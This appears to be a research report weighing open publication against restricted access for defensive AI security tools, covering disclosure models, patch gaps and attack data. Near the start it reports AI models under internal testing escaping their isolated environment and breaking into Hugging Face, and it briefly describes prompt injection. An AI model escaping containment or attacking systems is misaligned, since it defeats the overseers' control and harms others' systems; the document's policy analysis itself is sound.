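# Should defensive AI security tools be openly shared or tightly held?

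## The tools, the degrees of openness, and what attackers can learn

Defensive security tools protect computers, networks and software from people who try to break into them. Some now run on artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some protect AI models and the programs around them. The company, government agency or volunteer project that makes such a tool has to decide whom to share it with. It can publish the tool, making it available to anyone, or hold it in-house or within a chosen group. Publishing lets more defenders use the tool and fix its faults, but it also lets attackers study it, test attacks against it or, in some cases, attack with it.

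Security researchers have argued over this trade-off for decades, mainly about whether to publish software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced how AI researchers adopted the arguments from that debate, and warned that conclusions about software flaws might not hold for AI. The dispute became much sharper in July 2026, after OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Within about a week, many large technology companies had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. Dozens of companies, led by the chip maker NVIDIA, also formed an alliance to build open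 AI tools for defence.

### Three kinds of tool

A detection rule is a written description of activity that a security product should flag. Sigma, a free public collection, holds more than 3,000 rules. Each is a short text file describing entries to look for in a computer's logs, which record what programs and users do. A rule might flag a word processor that suddenly starts a command-line program, which ordinary documents should not cause. A converter translates the file into the query language of whichever monitoring product a defender uses, so customers of many vendors can use the same rule. Some rules describe a general technique, and others track a single campaign or piece of malware. A signature is the narrowest kind, matching one known file or pattern. Newer formats apply the same idea to AI. Agent Threat Rules, an open format that converts to Sigma, covers attacks on AI agents such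 as prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads.

A hardening module removes or shields a weakness. The most common example is the patch, a change to a program's code that closes a flaw, but secure configurations and filters on an AI model's inputs are also hardening modules. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founding statement of the July 2026 alliance, lists a simple example from AI called Safetensors. This Hugging Face file format stores a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Unlike some older formats, it does not let a file carry program code that runs when someone opens it. An attacker learns nothing useful from reading its specification, because the protection does not depend on secrecy.

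A defensive agent is an AI system that carries out security work over many steps, such as finding flaws, writing patches or investigating alerts. OpenAI's Codex Security monitors a software project's code, checks whether suspected flaws are real and proposes fixes. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April 2026. This is OpenAI's own count, and "contributed" could cover many levels of involvement.

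An agent combines a model with a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tasks and tools and checks its output. A maker can publish one part and withhold the other, but publishing only the harness is not necessarily safe. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on who should get access to AI with advanced hacking and security skills, cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which adding this kind of software let models carry out complex attack sequences that they had previously failed to complete.

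### Flaws and patches

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to prepare. To make counting easier, Google's threat analysts define it as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. An n-day is a flaw that has been disclosed but not yet fixed on every affected system. Attackers benefit from secrecy when they use a zero-day, and from other people's slowness to fix the flaw when they use an n-day.

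That slowness is called the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on affected systems. Willis (2025), writing for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, described an earlier delay called the upstream patch gap. The maker of a chip driver may have a fix ready before the phone companies that build on the driver include it in their own updates. A user is safe only when the update reaches the device, so the two delays add up.

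Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of managing the interval. The finder of a flaw tells the maintainer first and the public later. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors, defines it in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* as a process in which the two sides negotiate the timeline. Elsewhere CERT/CC says the purpose is to reduce the adversary's advantage while a fix is under way, and concedes that no formula minimises harm in every case. Google Project Zero (2019) instead attaches a fixed deadline to its reports. A vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it ships the fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix so that users have time to install it. CERT/CC classes fixed deadlines separately, as "responsible" disclosure, but in common usage coordinated disclosure covers both.

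In July 2025 the team added a trial step. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor and product and gives the deadline, but withholds all technical detail. This gives companies further down the supply chain time to prepare, and Willis argued that it gives attackers nothing they could use.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a scale. For AI models alone, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. Five broader degrees cover rules, modules and agents together.

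| Degree | Who can inspect the tool | Who can run it | Can the maker undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Anyone with the skill and hardware | No |
| Delayed publication | The maker and early recipients, then anyone | The maker and early recipients, then anyone | Only before the release date |
| Sharing in a closed group | Members | Members | In part: updates can stop, but copies remain |
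| Use through a monitored service | The maker | Accepted users, on machines the maker controls | Yes, except for results already delivered |
| No sharing | The maker | The maker | There is nothing to undo |

Publishing a model in full usually means open weights, which is less than open source. Most developers who release weights keep the training data and code private, and some attach restrictive licences. Developers cannot control a model once they release its weights. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, people who have downloaded the weights can copy, alter and share the model without the developer seeing. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined attacker will find a copy elsewhere. A published detection rule cannot be recalled either, but its author can replace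 it with a better one.

Project Zero's deadlines are one form of delayed publication. Another is the staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and watches for trouble. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to produce fake news in bulk. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Delaying a release helps only until someone else produces the same thing.

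Closed groups are routine in software maintenance. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for volunteer maintainers, includes steps for developing a patch in private and drawing up an embargo list of the parties told of the flaw before the public. Every member holds the material itself, so one careless member can make it public.

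In a monitored service, the tool stays on the maker's machines. Users send requests and get results, and the maker can watch the traffic, tighten the filters, close accounts or shut the service down. Restricted access means that only vetted people or organisations may use a held tool, and only under conditions, as with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These controls have gaps. OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models in settings where it keeps no record of use, because it cannot see what users are doing there. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted model through one of the company's vendors.

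Even a tool that its maker shares with nobody can be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but judged that security at some developers may not withstand sophisticated attackers. Withholding a tool also creates a risk that *Asymmetry by Design* calls an "offensive overhang". If a hostile state builds or steals an equivalent tool, it will face defenders who have never worked with one.

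### Three ways an attacker can gain

An attacker may read a tool, test attacks against it, or use it to attack.

A detection rule reveals what defenders look for and, by implication, what they overlook. Shevlane and Dafoe use "transferability" to mean how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into a better attack, and their example is a detection system whose design helps an attacker avoid it. A patch reveals where the flaw was, but this helps attackers only against systems that have not installed it, so the harm fades once the patch gap closes. An attacker who has learned what a detection rule covers can keep using that knowledge until someone rewrites the rule.

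Attackers can test a defensive tool without reading its rules. Anyone with a working copy of a rule set, or of a filter on an AI model's inputs, can try attacks in private, and no defender sees the failures. A customer who buys a security product can do the same without seeing the rules inside. Keeping the text of a rule secret therefore prevents reading but still allows much of the testing. A monitored service gives more protection because each attempt passes through the maker's machines and leaves a record. Attackers may also use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring would make a direct search harder.

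Attackers can use only some defensive tools to break into systems. Detection rules and Safetensors cannot do this, but an agent that finds flaws in order to fix them performs a task that attackers also need done. *Asymmetry by Design* gives the example of automated penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An intruder could use the same program to find a way in. The report finds heavy overlap between offensive and defensive skills, which makes tools of this kind dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) goes further and treats AI systems as largely neutral between the two, with the balance depending on circumstances such as who has access, how easily users can modify the system and how its maker releases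 it.

The main worry about detection rules is that attackers will read them and test against them. For defensive agents, it is that attackers will use them, although an agent that sorts security alerts is also a detector, and an attacker could probe it like a rule. Hardening modules vary most. A patch exposes an old flaw for a while, attackers can test an input filter for as long as it is in use, and a safe file format reveals almost nothing.

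### The main positions

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance want open models and tools to be the normal basis of defence, because defenders can inspect them, adapt them and run them on their own machines. They admit that attackers can misuse open models, but argue that closed models carry risks too and that safeguards, rules against misuse and quick repair are a better answer than denying defenders the tools.

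Supporters of restriction would give the strongest tools to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. They want defenders to fix as much as they can before attackers obtain anything comparable.

*Asymmetry by Design* takes a third view, that access should be decided tool by tool. It proposes actively promoting low-risk capabilities, managing access to moderately risky ones and denying access by default to the most dangerous. Under this approach, each decision depends on how capable the tool is, how securely a given defender can handle it and how much the rest of society relies on that defender.

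These camps overlap, with Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA all in both the alliance for open tools and the group of launch partners for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Much of the disagreement is about how soon attackers will have equivalent tools anyway. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, puts open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones and adds that attackers can remove the open models' safety training. He expects attackers to avoid monitored services, where dedicated teams would catch them, and concludes that closed models with monitoring should be widely available to defenders. Perrigo reported a common estimate of three to six months for the lag, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some five months earlier, had put it at less than a year. If the lag is that short, restriction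 gives little lasting protection. But a few months may be worth having if defenders use them well, and Willison, a software developer with no access to Mythos Preview, thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

A second disagreement is about who the restrictions would affect. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, gave the best case for them in a June 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She said that elite state hackers already have the skills, but limits on access can slow the growth in the number of other people able to mount sophisticated attacks. She then argued that this case fails in practice because fixing flaws and responding to break-ins require the same capabilities as exploiting flaws, and small organisations have the fewest staff to make up for a missing tool. Rohlf (2025), in *The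 definition of cyber "defense"*, adds that policymakers often think of defenders as the people who respond to incidents. Rules based on that view would harm the engineers it leaves out, who remove flaws before a product ships. Companies in this debate also have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones, and Aisle sells security.

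### What the evidence can show

The useful measure of a tool's release is how much harm it adds beyond what would have occurred without it. Policy writers call this marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as hard to estimate and warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount, can together add a large amount. Publication also has a marginal benefit, the attacks it prevents, which is even harder to observe.

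Formal models can identify the conditions under which publication favours defenders, such as a fix that is cheap and spreads quickly. Estimating how often those conditions hold requires data, and the records of attacks and patches have large gaps. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, but the count could include only exploitation that somebody detected and disclosed. They suspect that their figure of 14 for routers and other equipment at the edge of a network is too low, since most such equipment cannot run the usual detection software. A wave of attacks after a disclosure also doesn't show how many attackers already knew of the flaw.

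Observing detection tools in everyday use shows how long their rules keep working. But a rule may stop working either because attackers have read it or because they have moved on to something else. Experiments can separate these explanations by telling some test attackers about the defence but not others. These experiments are less realistic, though, because a researcher with weeks to spend on one target behaves differently from a criminal with thousands of targets to choose from.

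Case reports show that a kind of misuse or failure can happen, but not how often, because many victims keep quiet and prevented attacks leave little to write about. The companies that run release programmes publish counts of flaws found and fixed, but generally without a matching group of defenders who lacked the tool, so the programme's share of that work remains a guess. Of these sources, only expert judgement covers tools nobody has built yet, and it depends heavily on how the expert defines a defender.

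## What models of secrecy and disclosure predict

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The oldest argument for openness in security comes from the design of ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military codes, advised that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) cites this advice as an early source of the security profession's distrust of "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works.

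A cipher can survive theft because it has two parts, a method and a key. The method is the procedure for scrambling a message, and the key is a value that sets how the procedure runs for a particular user or day. In a toy cipher that turns letters into numbers, the method is the substitution and the key is the number that stands for A. Modern ciphers combine a public method with a long random key. An enemy who captures a key can read that user's messages, but the user can choose a new key, and the enemy has to start again.

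A detection rule, such as one that flags a word processor starting a command-line program, has no secret key that the defender can replace while keeping the rest. The description of the behaviour is all the protection there is, so publishing the rule reveals everything. If attackers read it and change what they do, somebody has to study the attacks again and write a different rule.

Hardening modules such as patches and the Safetensors file format are closer to ciphers, because they still protect a system after attackers have read them. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good argument for publishing patches and safe formats, but a weak one for publishing rules.

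### Swire's model of first and repeated attacks

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) examined how far Kerckhoffs's assumption held outside cryptography. Open-source programmers rejected security through obscurity, while armies hid their minefields. Swire argued that both could be right because they faced different kinds of attack.

His main example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. An intruder who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in. An intruder who has seen it will walk around it next time, and so will any friends he tells. Secrecy therefore protects the house well against a first attack but poorly against a repeated one. Whether a defender faces first attacks or repeated ones depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they share it.

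Computer attackers usually do well on all of these counts. Attempts take little effort, and when Swire wrote, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems. A hacker who wants to break a popular email program can buy or copy it as many times as he likes, and it doesn't matter if a few copies stop working. News of a successful attack can reach other hackers within the hour. Swire compared them to video-game players, who post walk-throughs and cheat codes online almost as soon as a game comes out.

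Swire developed the draft into a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines. He used "uniqueness" to mean how closely each attack resembles a first attempt. When uniqueness is low, attackers already know what the defender is hiding or will soon find out. Secrecy then protects little, and it still shuts out outsiders who might have improved the defence. The article sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

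| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Open-source programmers assume that attackers learn little from a disclosure, that outsiders will improve the design, and that the improvement will spread to other users. An army can expect attackers to learn a lot from a disclosure and outsiders to offer little help with where to lay mines, and it can inform its own people through a chain of command. Detection rules often fall under information sharing, where disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders and the model alone cannot determine whether to disclose.

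Swire thought that openness might suit firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion detection, the monitoring of a system for signs of a break-in. He reasoned that a trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing. That argument holds only while attackers cannot obtain the detection rules. A rule that a bank writes for its own network and never shares stays hidden as long as the bank's reactions don't reveal it. A rule that ships to thousands of customers inside a product is more like packaged software, because attackers can buy the product too.

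Defenders can also make repeated attacks more like first attempts by randomly changing their defences. Swire suggested that software makers might ship a program in fifty or even five million slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy could fail on the next. The variation then works like a key for a defence that has none. However, the variants may clash with other software, and frequent changes burden legitimate users. Swire gave the example of his government job, which had made him choose a new password every 90 days.

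### Objections from the Full Disclosure list

In August 2004 Swire posted the article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list where security researchers discussed and published flaws, and asked for comments. Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity replied in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), calling the article "academic fluff" and writing that comparisons with the physical world did not work for information. People know when a chair has been stolen from them, but they may not notice when someone has broken into their computer.

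Aitel's most specific complaint was about Swire's thought experiment, in which a program has twelve ways in and eleven of them freeze it permanently. Swire argued that a hacker with only one copy would find experimenting too risky. In a later post, Aitel pointed out that "attack" can mean either analysing a program or breaking into somebody's network. A researcher does the analysis first, on a machine he controls, where he can restore the program to an earlier state as often as he likes, so he loses nothing if a trap destroys his copy.

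Swire replied that some software runs only on other people's machines, and Aitel conceded that web applications were an exception. Swire also thought the objection supported his theory, because unlimited attempts were what he meant by low uniqueness. That seems right, but Aitel's distinction also matters for defensive tools. A tool that attackers can copy is like a program on the researcher's own machine, while a monitored service is like a web application.

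Other critics questioned the contrast between open source and the military. *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) includes comments from Barry Fitzgerald, who noted that free-software licences require people to share source code only with those to whom they distribute a program. Someone who modifies a program and keeps it in-house does not have to share the code. Open-source programmers and the military therefore agree that they may keep private what they do not distribute, and a company can support open source without publishing the rules it writes for its own network.

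Aitel also complained that Swire had never demonstrated his claim about uniqueness or defined what made secrecy "effective". The criticism is fair, since the model rates its factors only as high or low. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the article but thought the amount attackers learn from each attempt was harder to estimate than Swire had allowed. A defender who guesses too low will expect a secret to last for weeks and leave systems exposed when it lasts for days. Swire agreed that this amount was often hard to estimate.

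### Races to find the same flaw

For software flaws, other researchers have put the question in mathematical form, since attackers and defenders are looking for the same things. In 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed that openness could help both sides equally. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, began with a result from the study of software reliability. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and those that remain are harder and harder to trigger. After a long period *t* of testing and repair, the rate of security failures is roughly

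*K* / *t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the friendly testers had the code and the attackers do not, secrecy helps by lowering the attackers' success rate to *K*/λ*t*. If the friendly testers also lacked the code, they did only 1/λ as much effective testing and left more bugs in the product. Those extra bugs offset the attackers' slower search, so the rate is *K*/*t* again. If λ is seven, for example, a bug that would have taken ten minutes to find takes both sides 70 minutes.

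The result assumes that the system contains enough bugs for averages to apply, that people test at random, that both sides have the same access, and that somebody fixes what the testers report. Equal access sounds unrealistic for a commercial product, because the company's own staff can read the code. Anderson answered that a few dozen employees test the product for a year or so, and then tens of thousands of outside users do far more testing without the code. But a company that can now run large numbers of AI agents on its private code might do most of the testing itself, and the formula would then favor closed systems.

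Anderson did not think the two approaches were equal in practice, and much of his paper discusses why they differ. Source code makes it quicker to check whether a newly published type of attack works on a given system, which may help whichever side moves first. Vendors often fix flaws only when publicity forces them to. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame. Volunteers may also neglect dull components. Anderson doubted they would examine Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might.

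He thought the most important imbalance came from large numbers of rare bugs. If a system has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who needs only one will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that bug first. This favours attackers whether the code is open or closed, and it is a reason to expect that removing whole classes of flaw will help more than fixing flaws one at a time.

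Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch put this imbalance at the centre of their model in *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010). In a simple version, each person gets one look at the code. The attackers succeed if any of them finds any flaw, while the defenders have to find every flaw. The researchers considered this unrealistic because defenders only need to find each flaw before an attacker does. Their main model is therefore a separate race for each flaw, run in steps that can stand for days.

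Let *p* be the chance that at least one attacker finds a given flaw on a given day, and *q* the chance that at least one defender does. The probability that the defenders get there first is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*]

To be safe, the defenders have to win the race for every flaw, so with 15 flaws their probability of staying safe is the probability of winning one race raised to the 15th power. Even if they are certain to find a given flaw on the first day (*q* = 1), their probability of winning that race is only 1 − *p*, where *p* is the attackers' chance of finding it the same day, and adding volunteers cannot raise it further.

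The researchers modeled a million-line program with 15 security flaws and 500 attackers, and calculated how many defenders would give a 90% chance of winning all 15 races. If each defender had a 0.001% chance per day of finding a given flaw, and secrecy made the attackers' search ten times harder, a closed project would need 7,360 defenders. An open project would need 124,176. When the researchers raised each searcher's daily chance to 0.005%, the open project's chance of winning every race could not exceed 69%, however many defenders it had.

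These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Härtig and colleagues found no reliable data on the number of attackers, so they used 500 as a plausible guess. They also counted a tie as a win for the attackers, reasoning that a criminal can release something half-finished while a vendor has to test and distribute a patch. That rule produces the ceiling. If defenders won ties, a large enough group of them could win every race.

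Härtig and colleagues criticised Anderson for treating people as passive observers of software in which errors appear at random, but their own formula leads to the same result as his. When the daily chances are small, the outcome depends almost entirely on the ratio of *q* to *p*. A change that makes searching easier for everyone raises both and leaves the ratio unchanged. Secrecy does better in their example because they assume that defenders can always read the code, while attackers can read it only if it is open. Openness therefore gives up a tenfold advantage, and the project needs about ten times as many defenders to make up for it. For a 60% chance of winning, the open project needed 15,630 defenders and the closed one 1,455.

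The disagreement is therefore about who searches a closed system for flaws. If most searchers are insiders with full access, secrecy preserves an advantage that openness has to offset by attracting more searchers. Secrecy slows both attackers and defenders if most searchers are outsiders. Both models also leave out most of what happens after a defender finds a flaw. Härtig and colleagues said that the game shifts in favour of open source when a closed vendor delays fixing a known flaw, and they did not present their result as a reason to abandon open source.

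### Which hackers choose to look

These models take the number of searchers as given. Park and Park instead let hackers decide which system to examine. "Good" hackers report the flaws they find, and "bad" ones exploit or sell them. The two groups are equally skilled, but bad hackers generally expect larger rewards, because a serious flaw can be worth far more on the black market than as a reported bug. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Each hacker picks the target with the best expected return, allowing for the chance that someone else finds the flaw first.

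Higher costs drive away the people who expect to gain least, and these are more often good hackers. Park and Park proved that in every equilibrium (a pattern of choices from which no hacker would gain by changing course), if someone finds a flaw, the first finder is more likely to be a bad hacker when the system is closed than when it is open. With enough hackers, the overall probability that a bad hacker finds a flaw first is higher for closed systems too, provided that bad hackers are also more common among those expecting the very largest rewards.

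The simplest version of their model, with two hackers and two systems, has an exception in which obscurity can protect the closed system. If examining that system costs more than half of what a bad hacker would gain, everyone may leave it alone. AI tools that reduce the cost of analysing closed software would weaken this protection. They would also narrow the gap between open and closed systems, which the main result depends on.

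Park and Park's closed system has no employees who can read the code for free, the defenders that secrecy favours in the Härtig model. Their model also leaves out everything that happens after discovery. They noted that software maintainers are struggling to keep up with AI-generated reports of flaws, and suggested that a backlog could discourage good hackers from searching, because a report that nobody acts on is less rewarding. In their model, this makes closed systems look even worse. A backlog also weakens the assumption that a flaw is safe once a good hacker has found it, which matters at least as much for open systems.

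Detection works differently from flaw-finding. Pavlovic (2011) argued in *Gaming security by obscurity* that attackers lose their advantage once they are inside a system. Defenders have to cover every way in while attackers need only one, but after a break-in defenders need only one marker to recognise the attackers, who have to conceal all of their markers. He offered a sketch of a game and no data, but the argument suggests that organisations could share most detection rules and keep a few private. If an organisation used a hundred public rules and a few private ones, an intruder who had read all the public rules would still have to get past the private ones.

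### What a publication adds for each side

The race models also treat attackers as more or less alike, but a publication may be useless to one attacker, already known to another and a great help to a third. Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework around such differences. It is a checklist of factors, without an equation, for judging what a publication adds for attackers and for defenders.

The first factor in how much disclosure helps attackers is counterfactual possession, the chance that they would have had the same knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the chance that another researcher would soon have published the same thing. They thought that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This approach excludes one of the most common arguments in the 2026 dispute, that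 attackers will soon have equivalent open models whatever one company does. The advice makes sense in a field that can agree on norms, but it is harder to follow for a company that expects its competitors to publish regardless.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without money, equipment or skill. Knowledge can also transfer poorly from attack to defence. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for instance, doesn't help someone build a bomb shelter.

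The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing a ready-made attack program extends this zone down to people with almost no expertise, while releasing an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it up to very capable groups. In an AI release, scientific ideas help experts, code helps the less skilled, and model weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

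For a published detection rule, the middle band probably consists of criminals who can read the rule and adjust their tools but have no copy of the product to test against. State hackers have probably tested the product already. A published flaw-finding agent also helps less skilled attackers, because using it takes less skill than searching for flaws by hand.

To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can spread. These factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well have found the flaw on their own, so publication adds less to what they know.

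Disclosure works badly for physical locks because they are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, and fixing the problem would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. The researcher was following the habits of computer security, where flaws are easier to patch, and the locksmiths who called him irresponsible were reacting to that difference.

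Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI often resembled the locks. AI can imitate people, and the weakness it exploits may be an ordinary part of social life, such as recognising each other by voice, which criminals exploited when they faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Nobody can patch that habit, and society would lose something useful if people gave it up. Detectors of AI-generated content may not solve the problem, because attackers can train against them. The developers of the fake-news generator Grover found that output which had passed their detector was harder to catch. The defenders are often large technology companies, which are well placed to make the same discoveries without a publication. For these reasons Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

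They were writing in 2020, mainly about text generators and similar systems, and their reasoning fits some defensive security tools better than others. An AI agent that finds software flaws exploits weaknesses in digital systems, which they considered the easiest kind to fix at scale. Their case for caution is therefore weaker for such an agent, at least where maintainers can keep up with repairs. It is stronger for a detector or a filter on an AI model's inputs, because attackers can adapt to those, as happened with Grover's output.

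### A worked example of coverage and detection

Most of these models concern what attackers learn or find. Publication also puts a tool in the hands of more defenders, and a simple calculation shows how much that can matter. The figures below are invented for illustration. The calculation is

attacks stopped = share of organisations covered × detection rate

where the detection rate is the share of attacks that the tool catches at an organisation using it.

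| | Organisations covered | Detection rate | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, held | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| New tool, published | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Established product, held | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Established product, published | 90% | 50% | 45% |

When its maker publishes the new tool, attackers study it and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. But the share of organisations that have the tool rises from 10% to 60%, so it stops 30% of attacks instead of 8%. Publishing is worse than holding the tool only if the detection rate falls below about 13%, which is the share of attacks stopped before publication (8%) divided by the coverage afterwards (60%).

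Publication has the opposite effect for the established product. The product already protects 70% of organisations, so publication can add only 20 percentage points, and the same fall in detection reduces the share of attacks stopped from 56% to 45%. To break even, the product would still have to detect about 62% of attacks after publication. Publication therefore looks better the fewer defenders already have the tool. Differential access, in which chosen defenders get a tool before everyone else, is meant to raise coverage without reducing detection.

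The calculation assumes that every attack the tool detects fails, that organisations without it have no other protection, and that nobody updates the published tool after attackers adapt to it. Updates would raise the detection rate again and strengthen the case for publication. The calculation also leaves out attackers who use the tool, so it suits detection rules much better than agents that find flaws.

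The most important assumption is that attackers spread their attacks evenly across organisations. If the 10% of organisations with the held tool are instead large banks and ministries that receive half of all attacks, the held tool stops 40% of attacks. If publication extends the tool to another 50% of organisations, it covers about 78% of attacks but, at the lower detection rate, stops only 39% of all attacks. Publication then produces a slight loss instead of a large gain, and the break-even detection rate rises from 13% to about 51%.

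Attackers may also move to organisations that lack the tool, just as Anderson's Wild West bandits could choose any bank. If they could always recognise such organisations and switch to them freely, the tool would stop no attacks, whether published or held, and would only shift them to other organisations. Partial movement is more plausible. If half of the attacks aimed at organisations that have the tool go elsewhere, holding the tool stops 4% of all attacks and publishing it stops 15%, so publication is still better overall.

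Publishing the tool shifts attacks onto the organisations that still lack it. While the maker restricts access, those without the tool make up 90% of organisations and receive 95% of the attacks, slightly more than an even share. After publication they make up 40% of organisations and receive 70% of the attacks, or 1.75 times an even share. A small clinic that cannot install the published tool would face more attacks than it did when only a few large organisations had it.

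## Attack and patch data after vulnerabilities are disclosed

These models mostly rely on guesses about how quickly attackers react to a disclosure and how often two people find the same flaw. Since the early 2000s, other researchers have tried to measure both. Almost all of their data concerns software flaws and patches, so it is direct evidence about hardening modules but only indirect evidence about detection rules and agents.

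### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers connected to the internet. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are easy to recognise. They watched the machines for nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then used public detection signatures to link the traffic to 328 flaws they had picked at random from a public database.

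At any moment a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch, and some flaws changed status during the year. The researchers first compared how attacks on the three groups changed from one period to the next. Publishing a flaw without a patch appeared to add 0.74 attacks per host per day, and patching an already public flaw appeared to remove 0.48. Both figures are affected by a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks and patching makes almost no difference.

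The rest of the paper uses regression models instead of that table. They account for the time since publication, and their results are closer to what most people in the disclosure debate expected. Attacks jumped when a flaw became public and then declined. A patch for a known flaw reduced attacks. A patch for a secret flaw, which reveals the flaw and the fix together, caused a spike that later faded. The directions of these effects are plausible, but their sizes are not. Patching was estimated to prevent about 31 attacks per host per day, although the honeypots had recorded an average of less than one per flaw. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked ones drive the estimates.

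Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a vulnerability was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. They concluded that patches contain information that helps attackers build their tools faster. Part of the difference may come from the products involved, if vendors patch popular software sooner and attackers also prefer popular targets. The researchers noted that the honeypots missed attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The signatures could detect only kinds of attack that were already known.

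### Telling everyone at once

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied working businesses instead of decoys, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. A Temple University course summary dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007. They compared flaws that finders announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws they first reported privately.

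Full disclosure brought attacks sooner, spread them to more firms and raised the risk of a first attack on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. An earlier analysis, also of 960 firms, found slightly fewer attacks overall after immediate disclosure (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*).

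The two researchers explained the early end in an article for LSE Business Review. They argued that attackers drop a method when it stops working, so full disclosure must also have pushed defenders to protect themselves faster. They therefore did not recommend limited disclosure over full disclosure. Their explanation is reasonable, but the alerts record only attempted attacks, not whether a firm had installed a patch. Attackers might also have moved on to a newer flaw.

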